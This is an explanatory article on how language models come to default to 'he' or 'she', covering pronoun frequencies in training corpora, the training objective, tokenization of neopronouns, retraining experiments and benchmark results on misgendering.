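# Binary gender bias in language models and the limits of removing binary-gendered text from training data

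## Gender in English and how a language model learns it

A language model is a program that writes by predicting words. Binary gender bias is its tendency to treat a person as a man or a woman when the text leaves that person's gender open or states another gender. Suppose a hospital newsletter describes a nurse named Alex, who worked a double shift during a storm, without using a pronoun for Alex. A reader asks a chatbot for a summary, which begins, "Alex stayed on the ward because she was worried about her patients." The newsletter doesn't indicate Alex's gender. Alex could be a woman, a man or a non-binary person, meaning someone who doesn't identify exclusively as a man or a woman.

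English makes it easy to assign someone a binary gender by mistake, because a paragraph about one person nearly always needs a third-person pronoun, and the two most familiar, "he" and "she", both mark gender. Explaining why a model picks one of them requires some terms for gender and a basic account of how models learn from text.

### Gender, sex and gendered words

Most researchers who write about non-binary people and language models distinguish gender from sex. Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023), whose *MISGENDERED* tests whether models use a person's declared pronouns, tie sex to physical characteristics such as chromosomes and reproductive organs. They note that some people are intersex and fit neither the female nor the male category. Gender identity is a person's own experience of their gender. A transgender person's gender identity differs from the gender they were assigned at birth,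 while a cisgender person's matches it. Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021), in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, add gender expression, which covers hair, clothing and mannerisms and need not match a person's sex or gender identity.

Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, describe a simpler view that many people hold, a "folk" model in which gender follows from sex, comes in two categories and never changes. They reject the model as inaccurate, but it matters here because so much text is based on it.

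A model that reads about Alex has no access to Alex's body or sense of self, so any gender it assigns is a guess from cues in the text. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) uses "gender" to mean the category (girl, boy or non-binary) that a model attributes to the imaginary author of a child's piece of writing, and makes no claim about anyone's sex.

Some cues, such as "father" and "waitress", carry gender in their meaning, which linguists call lexical gender. Referential gender identifies a particular person as female, male or neuter, which English does mostly through pronouns. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) distinguishes both from grammatical gender, the sorting of all nouns into classes in languages such as French and Hindi. Binary-gendered language consists of the English words that mark a person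 as male or female, such as "he", "she", "Mrs", "brother" and "chairman". First names are a less reliable cue because their gender can vary by language. "Andrea", for example, is usually a man's name in Italian and a woman's in English, German and Spanish.

### The English pronoun sets

Each English pronoun set has five forms. Besides "he", "she" and singular "they" (used for one person), some people use neopronouns, which are coined third-person pronouns such as "xe" or "ze". The table gives four of the neopronoun sets that Hossain and colleagues used in their test.

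| Set | Subject | Object | Before a noun | Standing alone | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | he | him | his | his | himself |
| she | she | her | her | hers | herself |
| singular they | they | them | their | theirs | themself |
| xe | xe | xem | xyr | xyrs | xemself |
| ze | ze | zir | zir | zirs | zirself |
| ey | ey | em | eir | eirs | emself |
| thon | thon | thon | thons | thons | thonself |

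Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy (2022), in *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns*, argue that English pronouns have become an open class, like nouns, to which speakers can keep adding, so no finite table of them would be complete. They describe sets that people build from nouns ("star", "starself"), numbers and their own names. A person may use several sets, switch between them depending on the setting, or use no pronouns and go only by their name. Most of these forms are very rare in writing. In a large collection of Reddit threads, the same researchers counted "themself" 24,697 times and "xemself" 24 times.

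Knowing Alex's pronouns would still not tell us Alex's gender. Some non-binary people use "he" or "she", and some people who use "they" are not non-binary. Dev and colleagues surveyed 19 non-binary people who knew something about AI. Sixteen used "they", five used "she", three used "he" and one used "xe", with six using more than one set. Because the sample is tiny and all but two respondents were white, the proportions are weak evidence about non-binary people in general, but the responses are enough to rule out a one-to-one mapping between pronouns and gender. Devinney and colleagues consider pronouns one of the better proxies for gender in English, but an imperfect one.

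### Singular they, old and new

The use of singular *they* for someone whose gender is unknown or irrelevant dates from the Middle Ages. Heckel (2020), introducing a history of pronouns by the linguist Dennis Baron, puts the earliest recorded example in a 14th-century poem titled *William the Werewolf*. Its use for a particular non-binary person is much more recent. The Oxford English Dictionary's first example is a tweet from 2009, according to a linguist writing in City Journal.

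*The Chicago Manual of Style*, a standard guide for American publishers, accepted "they" for a person who does not identify with "he" or "she" in 2017, but it did not endorse both this and the generic use until 2024. A footnote in its 1993 edition had recommended a "revival" of singular "they", as the manual's principal reviser, Russell Harper, recalls in *5 Changes That Matter From The Chicago Manual of Style, 18th Edition*. The 2010 edition treated the generic use as ungrammatical in formal writing, and the manual still advised against it in formal prose in 2017. WHYY's *Merriam-Webster declares ‘they’ its 2019 word of the year* reports that Merriam-Webster, the American dictionary publisher, added the non-binary sense in September 2019 and that the American Psychological Association endorsed singular "they" in its style guide a month later.

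The *City Journal* writer accepts generic "they" as a natural development but advises speakers not to let others bully them into using it for a specific individual. The writer quotes the linguist Geoffrey Pullum, who calls the non-binary use "a radical break with all previous English grammar". In response to the complaint that singular "they" takes a plural verb, Merriam-Webster's *A Note on the Nonbinary 'They'* points out that "you" also began as a plural and still takes "are" when it refers to one person.

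This history affects language models because their training text spans all of it. Much edited English comes from years when a careful copy editor would have removed singular "they". Where "they" does appear, whether it refers to one person or several is usually hard to determine automatically.

### How a model learns to predict words

Developers begin with a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Software splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A common word such as "she" is usually one token, while a rarer one such as "nonbinary" may be split into "non", "bi" and "nary", an example from Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*. During pretraining, the model repeatedly receives some text and assigns a probability to every token that could fill a gap. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers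 to make the original token more probable. Most current chatbots are trained to predict the next token. Masked models such as BERT, an influential older system, instead predict a hidden token from the words on both sides. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, stress that nobody labels the text by hand, since the text itself supplies the right answers.

The standard penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and training minimizes the total. For a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the penalty is

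$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Suppose that, leaving aside all other words, "her" follows phrases like "the nurse picked up" 60 percent of the time in the corpus, "his" 35 percent and "their" 5 percent. A model that gave the three pronouns equal probabilities would receive an average penalty of about 1.10. A model that gave them probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 would receive about 0.82, the lowest possible average. Training therefore rewards the model for matching the word frequencies in its corpus, whatever they are. If the chatbot then always writes the most probable word, it will write "her" every time, even though "her" appears only 60 percent of the time in the corpus.

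Two kinds of further training turn a pretrained model into a chatbot. Fine-tuning trains it on a smaller set of text, often example questions with good answers. Preference training makes it more likely to give answers that people, or models used in their place, rate more highly.

Much more training goes into pretraining than into the stages that follow it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and code are all public. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, pretraining and two shorter stages that extend it took about 47 of the roughly 56 days of training, and everything after that took nine.

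### Binary bias and stereotyping

Research on gender bias has mostly dealt with stereotypes about women and men, such as the assumption that a doctor is a man and a nurse a woman. Binary gender bias is a separate fault, and a model can have either without the other.

Suppose a model writes 100 short stories about a doctor, from a prompt that leaves the doctor's gender open. If 90 of the doctors are "he" and 10 are "she", the model stereotypes. Retraining it until the split is 50 to 50 removes the stereotype, but every doctor is still a man or a woman. Another model might write 45 doctors as "he", 5 as "she" and 50 as "they". This model is less binary, but it still stereotypes, because it uses "he" for nine times as many doctors as "she". The ratio of "he" to "she" measures the stereotype, and the share of doctors who get either pronoun measures how binary the model's writing is. People disagree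 about how large that share should be.

Some well-known methods for reducing stereotypes in language models assume that gender is binary. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be added to or subtracted from others. Hafner and colleagues revisit a 2016 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that in one set of embeddings, "computer programmer" plus "woman" minus "man" landed near "homemaker". Bolukbasi and colleagues judged that link inappropriate and devised a way to remove it. Replacing "he" with "she" also led from "prostate cancer" to "ovarian cancer", a link they judged appropriate and took care to preserve. Their method therefore weakens a stereotype about jobs but fixes "he" and "she" as two poles, each with its own anatomy, which leaves no place for a man with ovaries. In *Some Myths About Bias*, Calado makes the related criticism that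 embedding methods generally treat the relation between genders as symmetrical, so that bias becomes something to balance between two sides.

### Gendering, misgendering and erasure

When the chatbot wrote "she" for Alex, it gendered Alex, meaning it assigned a gender that the text does not give. People do this constantly. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) cites experiments in which people inferred gender from voices, faces and ways of moving. If Alex is a woman who uses "she", the guess did her no obvious harm. If Alex is a man or uses only "they", the chatbot also misgendered Alex, which means referring to a person with gendered words that do not match their gender. A model can misgender Alex even when it has been given the right pronoun, for example by writing "he" after reading that Alex uses "xe".

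Erasure, which Dev and colleagues define as the invalidation or obscuring of non-binary identities, on purpose or by accident, works on a larger scale. One summary with a wrong pronoun has a small effect, but a system that turns every Alex into a man or a woman gives readers the impression that non-binary people don't exist. The researchers hypothesize a cycle: models learn from text in which non-binary people rarely appear, readers take the output as accurate, writers leave non-binary people out of new work, and later models learn from that work. Their survey of 19 people could not test this hypothesis.

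Stańczak and Augenstein distinguish representational harms, which affect how a group is portrayed, from allocational harms, in which a system withholds money, work or services. Binary bias can lead to both. One worry among Dev and colleagues' respondents was that an insurer's software might reject a claim because a diagnosis did not seem to fit the patient's pronouns.

### How bias research has counted gender

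Most research on gender bias in language technology has considered only two genders. Devinney and colleagues examined how 176 papers on the subject treated gender. Of the 126 papers they collected in 2020, 118 (93.6 percent) considered only men and women. So did 41 (82 percent) of a second set, a random sample of 50 papers from 2020 and 2021. The total is 159 of 176, or about 90 percent. Hafner and colleagues report the figure as over 93 percent of all 176 papers, but that percentage applies only to the first set.

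If anything, the first-batch figure understates how common the binary approach was. Seven papers in that batch contained too little information for Devinney and colleagues to infer any model of gender, and they did not count those as binary. Of the 119 papers whose approach they could identify, 118 used two genders. Slightly more than half of the papers in each batch never explained what they meant by gender (69 of 126 in the first and 26 of 50 in the second).

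In about a fifth of the first batch and a third of the second, researchers acknowledged that gender is not binary but still used two categories. The acknowledgement was typically a sentence in a footnote or among the limitations. One team said it assumed male and female "to be compatible with existing datasets". Others could not find enough examples of neopronouns to study. Stańczak and Augenstein reviewed 304 papers up to mid-2021 and also found that most treated gender as binary, although the two surveys draw on much the same literature. Neither covers the years since, in which more researchers have tested singular "they" and neopronouns directly.

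This habit shaped how researchers measure bias. The most common measure in Devinney and colleagues' survey, used in 72 of the 176 papers, compares a system's accuracy for women with its accuracy for men. A model that never uses "they" for a single person can get a perfect score on this measure.

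## How training text and tokenization produce a binary default

A chatbot that defaults to "she" for Alex learned to do so from its training text. English writers use "he" and "she" very often, use "they" mostly for groups, and hardly ever use neopronouns. Training turns these proportions into probabilities, and tokenization, which splits text into smaller units, makes the rarest pronouns harder to learn.

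### How often each pronoun appears

Dev and colleagues counted pronouns in a March 2021 copy of English Wikipedia, which held 4.5 billion tokens. "He" appeared over 15 million times, "they" 4.9 million times and "she" 4.8 million times. "Ze" appeared about 7,400 times, "xe" 4,500 and "ey" 2,900, so "he" was more than 3,000 times as common as "xe".

Even these small counts are too high, because most of the strings counted were not pronouns. "Xe" was usually the name of an organization, and "ze" was usually a Polish word. One "ey" came from a passage about Faroese diphthongs, and one "zir" came from the name of a village that troops captured in 1916. A large share of the uses of "they" were plural, but the researchers give no exact figure.

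Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern in three other collections: C4, a large body of web text; OpenWebText, a smaller one; and the Pile, a curated mix of English sources. The table shows the figures for these collections beside the Wikipedia counts.

| Pronoun | Wikipedia | C4 | OpenWebText | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | over 15 million | 552.7 million | 15.8 million | 161.9 million |
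| she | 4.8 million | 348.0 million | 5.5 million | 68.0 million |
| they | 4.9 million | 769.3 million | 13.5 million | 180.4 million |
| xe | 4,500 | 2.5 million | 2,300 | 133,400 |
| ze | 7,400 | 1.8 million | 3,300 | 177,200 |

Hossain and colleagues describe their figures as word counts in one place and document counts in another, so the ratios within a column are more useful than the totals. These raw counts also include many strings that only look like pronouns. A top search result in C4 for the neopronoun "co" was a list of Colorado towns that included the state's postal abbreviation, "CO". The top results for "they" used the word as a plural.

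All four collections date from 2021 or earlier, and few counts have been published for newer ones. The closest is in *AboutMe* (2024), a study of how the filters developers apply to web text affect different kinds of pages. Its researchers gathered 10.3 million "about" pages, where people and organizations describe themselves. They searched for pages that contained at least two forms from one neopronoun set and used that set more than the common pronouns, then checked samples by hand. They estimated that only about 21 pages used neopronouns as pronouns. They consider this an undercount because they did not check the pages their search missed. If the true number were 100 times higher, it would still be only about one page in 5,000.

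*AboutMe* does not count singular "they" because it could not be separated automatically from the plural. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of "they". Plural "they" refers to a group, generic "they" to anyone who fits a description ("any expert worth their salt"), and specific "they" to one particular person. Among 1,116 natural uses that Hartmann had collected for earlier projects, mostly from Reddit, the plural was by far the most common. Plural uses give a model little evidence about when to use "they" for a particular person.

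Words for non-binary people are scarce as well. In a table of English word frequencies from Dev and colleagues, "he" makes up 0.49 percent of all words and "nonbinary" 0.00002 percent, or about one "nonbinary" for every 25,000 instances of "he". The shortage of balanced text extends beyond pretraining. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examines mentions of 15 occupations in a fine-tuning set for the Olmo 3 models. For most of the occupations, the mentions labelled male or female were predominantly male.

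### What early models learned from scarce pronouns

Dev and colleagues also tested what two older systems had learned from such text. GloVe gives each word one fixed embedding, based on the words that often appear near it. In embeddings built from Wikipedia, the nearest neighbours of "she" included "her", "woman" and "herself". The nearest neighbours of "xe" were "xa", "gtx", "xf", "tl" and "py". These are mostly fragments and abbreviations, and none of them indicates that "xe" refers to a person.

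The researchers then compared gendered words with occupations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. "Doctor" scored 0.81 with "man", 0.79 with "woman" and 0.04 with "nonbinary". "Nurse" scored 0.62, 0.75 and 0.13 with the same words. "Man" was slightly closer to "doctor" and "woman" was closer to "nurse", while "nonbinary" was close to neither job. Non-binary words also had more negative associations than binary ones, though with embeddings this poor, some of that gap may reflect how rarely the words appear rather than hostility in the text.

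BERT, the masked model, allowed a more direct test because it can fill in a missing pronoun. Dev and colleagues gave it sentences that named an occupation and left the pronoun blank. The table shows the average probability BERT assigned to each pronoun.

| Occupations | he | she | they |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Stereotypically female | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
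| 180 popular occupations | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The stereotype moves probability between "he" and "she" but hardly touches "they". "Xe" got less than 0.00003 in every row.

Another test checked whether BERT would reuse the pronoun a sentence had given for a person. For example, "Alex went to the hospital for his appointment" was followed by a sentence with a gap before "was feeling sick". With 919 names that were unisex or only weakly tied to one gender, BERT filled the gap correctly 86 percent of the time for "he", 79 percent for "she", 52 percent for "they" and never for "xe" or "ze".

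Those last three figures probably make BERT look worse than it was. Several of the sentences have "was" or "is" after the gap, which fits "he" and "she" but not "they". "Xe" and "ze" were not in BERT's vocabulary, so it could not fill the gap with either word as a single token.

BERT also had trouble telling singular "they" from plural "they". Dev and colleagues trained one BERT classifier to separate the two uses and another to separate "he" from plural "they", hiding the pronoun each time. On new sentences with a plural "they", the first classifier was right 67.7 percent of the time and the second 83.3 percent.

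Current models are much better at a related task, telling apart the three kinds of "they". Hartmann tested more than 40 model set-ups on 174 Reddit comments, balanced across the three kinds. The best set-up, the open model Kimi K3 with web search, labelled 94.5 percent correctly. The majority vote of the human annotators with a language background reached 86.2 percent, and the best individual scored 95.7 percent on a smaller set. Kimi K3 made no mistakes on plural "they" but was significantly less accurate on the specific singular. Models have also improved at using pronouns that a prompt states. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) reports that one model was over 95 percent accurate on most neopronouns. Neither result measures which pronoun a model will write when the text leaves gender open.

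### How training turns frequencies into a default

The pretraining penalty rewards a model for matching the word frequencies in its corpus, and a short derivation shows why. Suppose a phrase occurs many times in the corpus, and a fraction $q_i$ of those occurrences continue with word $i$. If the model gives that word probability $p_i$, its average penalty is the cross-entropy on the left:

$$-\sum_i q_i \log p_i = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i + \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

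The first term on the right depends only on the text, so training can't change it. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. Otherwise it is positive. This follows from the fact that $\log x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$:

$$\sum_i q_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i} \le \sum_i q_i \left(\frac{p_i}{q_i} - 1\right) = \sum_i p_i - \sum_i q_i = 0.$$

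The average penalty is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies exactly.

Suppose that "the nurse said that" occurs 1,000 times, followed by "she" 700 times, "he" 150 times and "they" 150 times. The table compares three sets of probabilities.

| she | he | they | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.40 |

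Training does not push the model to exaggerate, because a model that nearly rules out "he" and "they" has the highest penalty of the three. The exaggeration comes later, when the program chooses a word. If it always takes the most likely one, it writes "she" for every nurse, including the 300 who were "he" or "they". If it draws words at random according to their probabilities, it writes "she" about 700 times. Developers can also get a result in between by adjusting the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, so "she" rises to 92 percent and "they" falls to 4 percent.

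The relevant word frequencies are those that follow a particular context. If a text has just said that Alex uses "they", most writers will continue with "they", and nothing in the training objective prevents a model from matching them. But most long contexts occur only once, so a model has to rely on similar ones, and a name can affect its prediction more than a statement about pronouns.

Hossain and colleagues found signs of this in older models. Even when the prompt stated that a person used "she", the models chose the correct pronoun 91.4 percent of the time for typically female names and 44.2 percent for typically male ones. For "he", accuracy was 34.7 percent with female names and 92.1 percent with male ones. For "they", it was between 27 and 39 percent whatever the name. The models handled neopronouns best with names such as "Britain", "Vegas" and "Shell", which the training text would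 rarely have paired with "he" or "she".

Training also does little to make a model learn rare pronouns. If a model gave every "xe" in Wikipedia a probability of one in a million, the penalty for each would be 13.8, but all 4,500 together would add only about 0.000014 to the average penalty per token. A slight improvement in predicting a common word would more than offset that.

In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia and inspected it at many points during training to see how it learned to represent gender. They used 82 word pairs, such as "son" and "daughter", to train a classifier that judged from a word's embedding whether the word was male or female. After the model had made three passes through the text, the classifier was about 93 percent accurate. Using only a single number from each embedding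 eventually gave about 90 percent accuracy. That number mostly separated female words from all other words, while information about male words was spread across the rest of the embedding.

The researchers connect this to earlier work in which a model defaulted to the masculine and predicted a feminine word only after explicit evidence. They also found that "nurse", which appeared 783 times, leaned female earlier in training than "receptionist", which appeared 66 times. They suspect word frequency explains the difference. Their classifier had only two categories, so the experiment could not detect a representation of any other gender.

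### Changing the text to test the cause

Most of this evidence is correlational. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports that many models replace a neopronoun in the prompt with "he" or "she", and attributes this to training corpora where those two pronouns dominate. *WinoPron* (2024) describes a similar effect within a single pronoun set. One of the best models it tested correctly identified whom a pronoun referred to 94.3 percent of the time for subject forms such as "he", but 81.9 percent for object forms such as "him". The researchers suggest this is partly because "him" is about half as common as "he" in large corpora. Frequency is a plausible explanation in both cases, but changing the text and retraining the model would be a stronger test.

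In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) used a family of models whose training data and order are public. They reran the last 7 or 21 percent of training after changing most of the pronouns in the text to feminine ones. The retrained models showed less bias on the target benchmark.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a narrower change to two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They tested whether a model could tell which person the pronoun meant in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". They selected sentence pairs that a partly trained model got right only when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. They then searched the batch of training text that the model had read just before that point, found every document that mentioned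 the professions concerned and swapped its stereotypical pronouns for the opposite ones. Finally, they took a copy of the model saved before that batch and trained it on the edited text and, for comparison, on the original.

The edits changed between 4.5 and 12.1 percent of the documents but at most 0.7 percent of the tokens. Bias fell in both models, for both male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped professions. Each test used between 18 and 91 sentence pairs. The researchers ran each condition three times because identical runs gave slightly different results. They do not claim that pronoun counts are the only cause.

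Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the pronouns in a corpus affect the pronouns a model predicts. Adding singular "they" to a corpus should have a similar effect, since the training objective treats all words alike, but both experiments tested only "he" and "she".

### How tokenization splits rare pronouns

A pronoun's rarity also affects how it is tokenized. Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Tokenization Matters* that models misgender people who use neopronouns partly because tokenizers break those words into pieces. Most popular language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary of tokens from a sample of text. It starts with single letters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers have chosen.

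Suppose the sample contains only five different words: "he" 40 times, "her" 30 times, "fir" 10 times, "sir" 8 times and "xir" once. With room for five merges, the procedure runs as follows.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 70 | he |
| 2 | he + r | 30 | her |
| 3 | i + r | 19 | ir |
| 4 | f + ir | 10 | fir |
| 5 | s + ir | 8 | sir |

"Her" is now one token, while "xir" is still two, "x" and "ir", which a sixth merge would have joined. On a real corpus, the tokenizer merges tens of thousands of more frequent pairs first, regardless of grammar. The tokenizer for the Pythia models has about 50,000 entries, and its developers trained it on the Pile, where "he" outnumbers "xe" by more than 1,000 to one.

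Splitting a word makes it harder to learn because its pieces also appear in other words. The token "ir" has the same embedding in all of them, so the model has to use context to identify "x" followed by "ir" as a pronoun.

Ovalle and colleagues list the splits for "he", "she" and nine neopronoun sets. The table shows some of these splits, including those for a variant of the "xe" set that uses "xir" where other writers use "xyr".

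| Set | Subject | Object | Before a noun | Standing alone | Reflexive | Pieces per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | he | him | his | his | him + self | 1.2 |
| she | she | her | her | hers | her + self | 1.2 |
| xe | xe | x + em | x + ir | x + irs | x + ir + self | 2.0 |
| fae | f + ae | fa + er | fa + er | fa + ers | fa + ers + elf | 2.2 |
| ve | ve | ver | vis | vis | vers + elf | 1.2 |

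Across all the forms, "he" and "she" average 1.20 tokens per word and the neopronouns average 1.87. But the neopronoun sets vary a good deal, and the "ve" set splits no more than "he" or "she" does, presumably because its forms look like common pieces of other words.

The researchers then tested Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt stated a person's pronouns, and the model had to choose the right one to fill a gap in a later sentence. Without further training, the models were right 73 to 97 percent of the time for "he", 56 to 76 percent for "she" and less than 1 percent for "xe".

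Two more tests checked whether the models treated "xe" as a pronoun. In the first, the models had to prefer the correct form of a pronoun, as in "she went to the store" over "hers went to the store". They chose the wrong form of "xe" 76 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 3 to 8 percent for "he". In the second, they had to avoid putting a word such as "the" or "those" before the pronoun. They failed 85 to 95 percent of the time for "xe" and at most 24 percent of the time for "he".

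Models that made more of these grammatical errors with a pronoun also misgendered more, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.63. Ovalle and colleagues take this as a sign that poor grammar leads to misgendering. Rarity might also cause both problems, since "xe" was the only rare pronoun in the comparison.

### Keeping neopronouns whole

To test a fix, Ovalle and colleagues added the "xe" forms to the tokenizer as whole tokens, each with a new embedding, a method they call pronoun tokenization parity. They fine-tuned models with and without these tokens on Wikipedia biographies in which they had replaced between 10 and 50 percent of the binary pronouns with forms of "xe". They trained either every layer of the model or only its embeddings.

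The table gives the accuracy of the 70-million-parameter model on "xe". Before fine-tuning it was 0.7 percent.

| Pronouns changed to "xe" | What was trained | Ordinary tokens | Whole tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All layers | 14.5% | 37.8% |
| 10% | Embeddings only | 16.8% | 53.6% |
| 50% | All layers | 14.1% | 26.7% |
| 50% | Embeddings only | 18.5% | 58.4% |

The headline result is a rise in accuracy from 14.1 to 58.4 percent, but that comparison changes both the tokenizer and the layers trained. Changing only the tokenizer raised accuracy from 14.1 to 26.7 percent when all layers were trained, and from 18.5 to 58.4 percent when only the embeddings were trained. Whole tokens improved accuracy in every like-for-like comparison, by about 13 to 40 percentage points.

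With ordinary tokens and all layers trained, accuracy was no higher when half the pronouns in the fine-tuning data were "xe" than when a tenth were. For this small model, how the tokenizer split the word mattered more than how often the word appeared in fine-tuning.

The larger models improved too. With 10 percent of the pronouns changed and all layers trained, whole tokens raised accuracy from 15.6 to 30.9 percent at 160 million parameters, from 18.4 to 56.2 percent at 410 million, and from 17.9 to 45.0 percent at 1.4 billion.

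In the run that reached 58.4 percent on "xe", the repair lowered accuracy on "he" from 96.8 to 77.5 percent and on "she" from 71.6 to 58.2 percent. Training all layers with whole tokens avoided most of this loss and improved accuracy on "she", but accuracy on "xe" was far lower. Ovalle and colleagues consider the trade-off acceptable because it helps the people the model served worst, and they leave it to those affected to decide the right balance.

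These comparisons isolate the effect of whole tokens during fine-tuning, but they don't show how much of the original failure came from tokenization. The subject form "xe" was already a single token, yet the untreated models scored under 1 percent on the "xe" set as a whole, so they are unlikely to have done well on "xe" itself. Being rare was apparently enough to make a model fail on a whole token. The "ve" set would have been a useful comparison because it is rare but hardly split, but the experiments covered only "he", "she" and "xe". A more decisive test would pretrain the same model twice from scratch, with a different tokenizer each time.

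All the models were also small by current standards, and size can change how word frequency affects performance. In other experiments with the Pythia models, Biderman and colleagues found that accuracy on a task correlated with how often the relevant terms appeared in the training text, but only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, twice the size of the largest model in the tokenization study. The high neopronoun scores of some newer models suggest that a large enough model can overcome the problem of split words.

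Models probably avoid singular "they" because training text contains too few examples of it and because the decoding step picks the most probable word. Tokenization doesn't explain the avoidance, since "they" is a common word and a single token in most vocabularies.

### When model output becomes training text

People publish text that chatbots have written, and developers later collect some of it for new training data. If that text is more binary than human writing, later models could become more binary. This is part of the cycle of erasure that Dev and colleagues hypothesize.

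Experiments support some parts of the cycle. Models replace neopronouns with "he" and "she", and changing the pronouns in a corpus changes a model's behaviour. It is unknown how far chatbots have altered the mix of pronouns in new corpora, or whether reading their output makes people write less about non-binary people.

The invented example in which 15 percent of the nurses are "they" shows why that last point matters. If a tenth of the next corpus comes from a chatbot that always writes "she" and the rest keeps the old proportions, the share of "they" falls to 13.5 percent. If developers build each new corpus from the previous one in the same way, the share falls to about 5 percent after ten rounds. But if the other nine tenths is always new writing by people who still use "they" 15 percent of the time, the share stays at 13.5 percent. It keeps falling only if old text continues to circulate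 or people start to write like the chatbot.

The result also depends on how the chatbot chooses pronouns. One that draws them in proportion to their frequency would, on average, leave the 15 percent unchanged, while one that later training had pushed towards "they" would raise it. In the *GIFI* tests, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash replaced neopronouns with "they" more often than any other model, and the researchers suggest that its later training caused this. If enough published text came from models like that, the feedback would make new corpora less binary.

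## What models do when gender is stated and when it is left open

A chatbot that summarizes a text about Alex has to keep using Alex's pronouns if the text states them, and avoid guessing if the text leaves Alex's gender open. Models have become much better at using stated pronouns since 2023. There is less evidence on texts that leave gender open, but the models tested on them often guess.

### When the prompt states a person's pronouns

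Hossain and colleagues built their MISGENDERED test from short items that state a person's pronouns and then leave a gap for one of them. One item gives Aamari's pronouns as "xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", followed by "Aamari was very stoic" and a gap before "rarely showed any emotion". The right answer is "Xe", but GPT-J, an open model from 2021, chose "He". The researchers wrote ten templates for each of the five grammatical forms and combined them with 500 first names and 11 pronoun sets to produce 3.8 million items.

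For each item, the researchers counted as the model's answer whichever of the 11 pronouns in the right grammatical form it assigned the highest probability. On average, the models were right 75.9 percent of the time for "he" and "she", 34.2 percent for singular "they" and 7.7 percent for neopronouns. The neopronoun score was slightly below the roughly 9 percent expected from random guessing because the models assigned higher probabilities to more familiar pronouns than to the ones in the prompt.

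The models came from seven families, including GPT-2 and the first LLaMA. The largest had about 7 billion parameters, and none was a chatbot. Accuracy also depended on how the prompt stated the pronouns. On neopronouns, it was 9.5 percent with a full sentence ("Aamari's pronouns are ...") and 5.9 percent with the pronouns in brackets after the name. On "they", it was higher with brackets, at 40.9 percent, than with a full sentence, at 27.4 percent. Adding solved examples to the prompt helped a lot, but accuracy on neopronouns never rose above 64.7 percent, even with 20 examples.

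*Do They Understand Them?* updates the test as MISGENDERED+ and applies it to five newer models as they stood in July 2025. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models were given no solved examples.

| Model | he | she | they | xe | ze | Worst neopronoun set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 96.1 | 97.1 | 95.3 (vi) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.2 | 94.1 | 99.1 | 100 | 99.4 | 92.9 (vi) |
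| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3 | 86.4 | 94.2 | 71.5 | 80.2 | 64.9 (e) |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 | 88.8 | 64.4 | 55.7 | 70.4 | 49.1 (thon) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 46.5 | 31.2 | 1.2 (vi) |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored above 90 percent on every pronoun set, and Claude did better on "xe" than on "he". This may be partly because the prompt lists all the forms, so a model can copy the right one even if it has rarely seen the word and its tokenizer splits it into pieces. The scores therefore show that a model can follow a stated preference, which is what a person who uses "xe" needs, but not that it learned the pronoun from its training text.

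Without solved examples, DeepSeek-V3 correctly used a person's stated pronoun only 21.0 percent of the time for "he" and 24.0 percent for "they", which is surprisingly low for a model that writes fluent English. A few solved examples raised its accuracy to 77.9 and 99.7 percent. It probably misinterpreted the required answer format without them, in which case the lower scores are weak evidence about misgendering. The researchers suggest that its developers used less English text and paid less attention to inclusive English, but it averaged 95.1 percent on another task in the same study that also required reading pronouns in English sentences.

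Solved examples did not always help. They lowered Claude's accuracy on "she" from 94.1 to 89.0 percent and GPT-4o's on "he" from 96.3 to 93.3 percent. Neither model can have lost the ability to use such common words, so differences of a few points on this test probably mean little.

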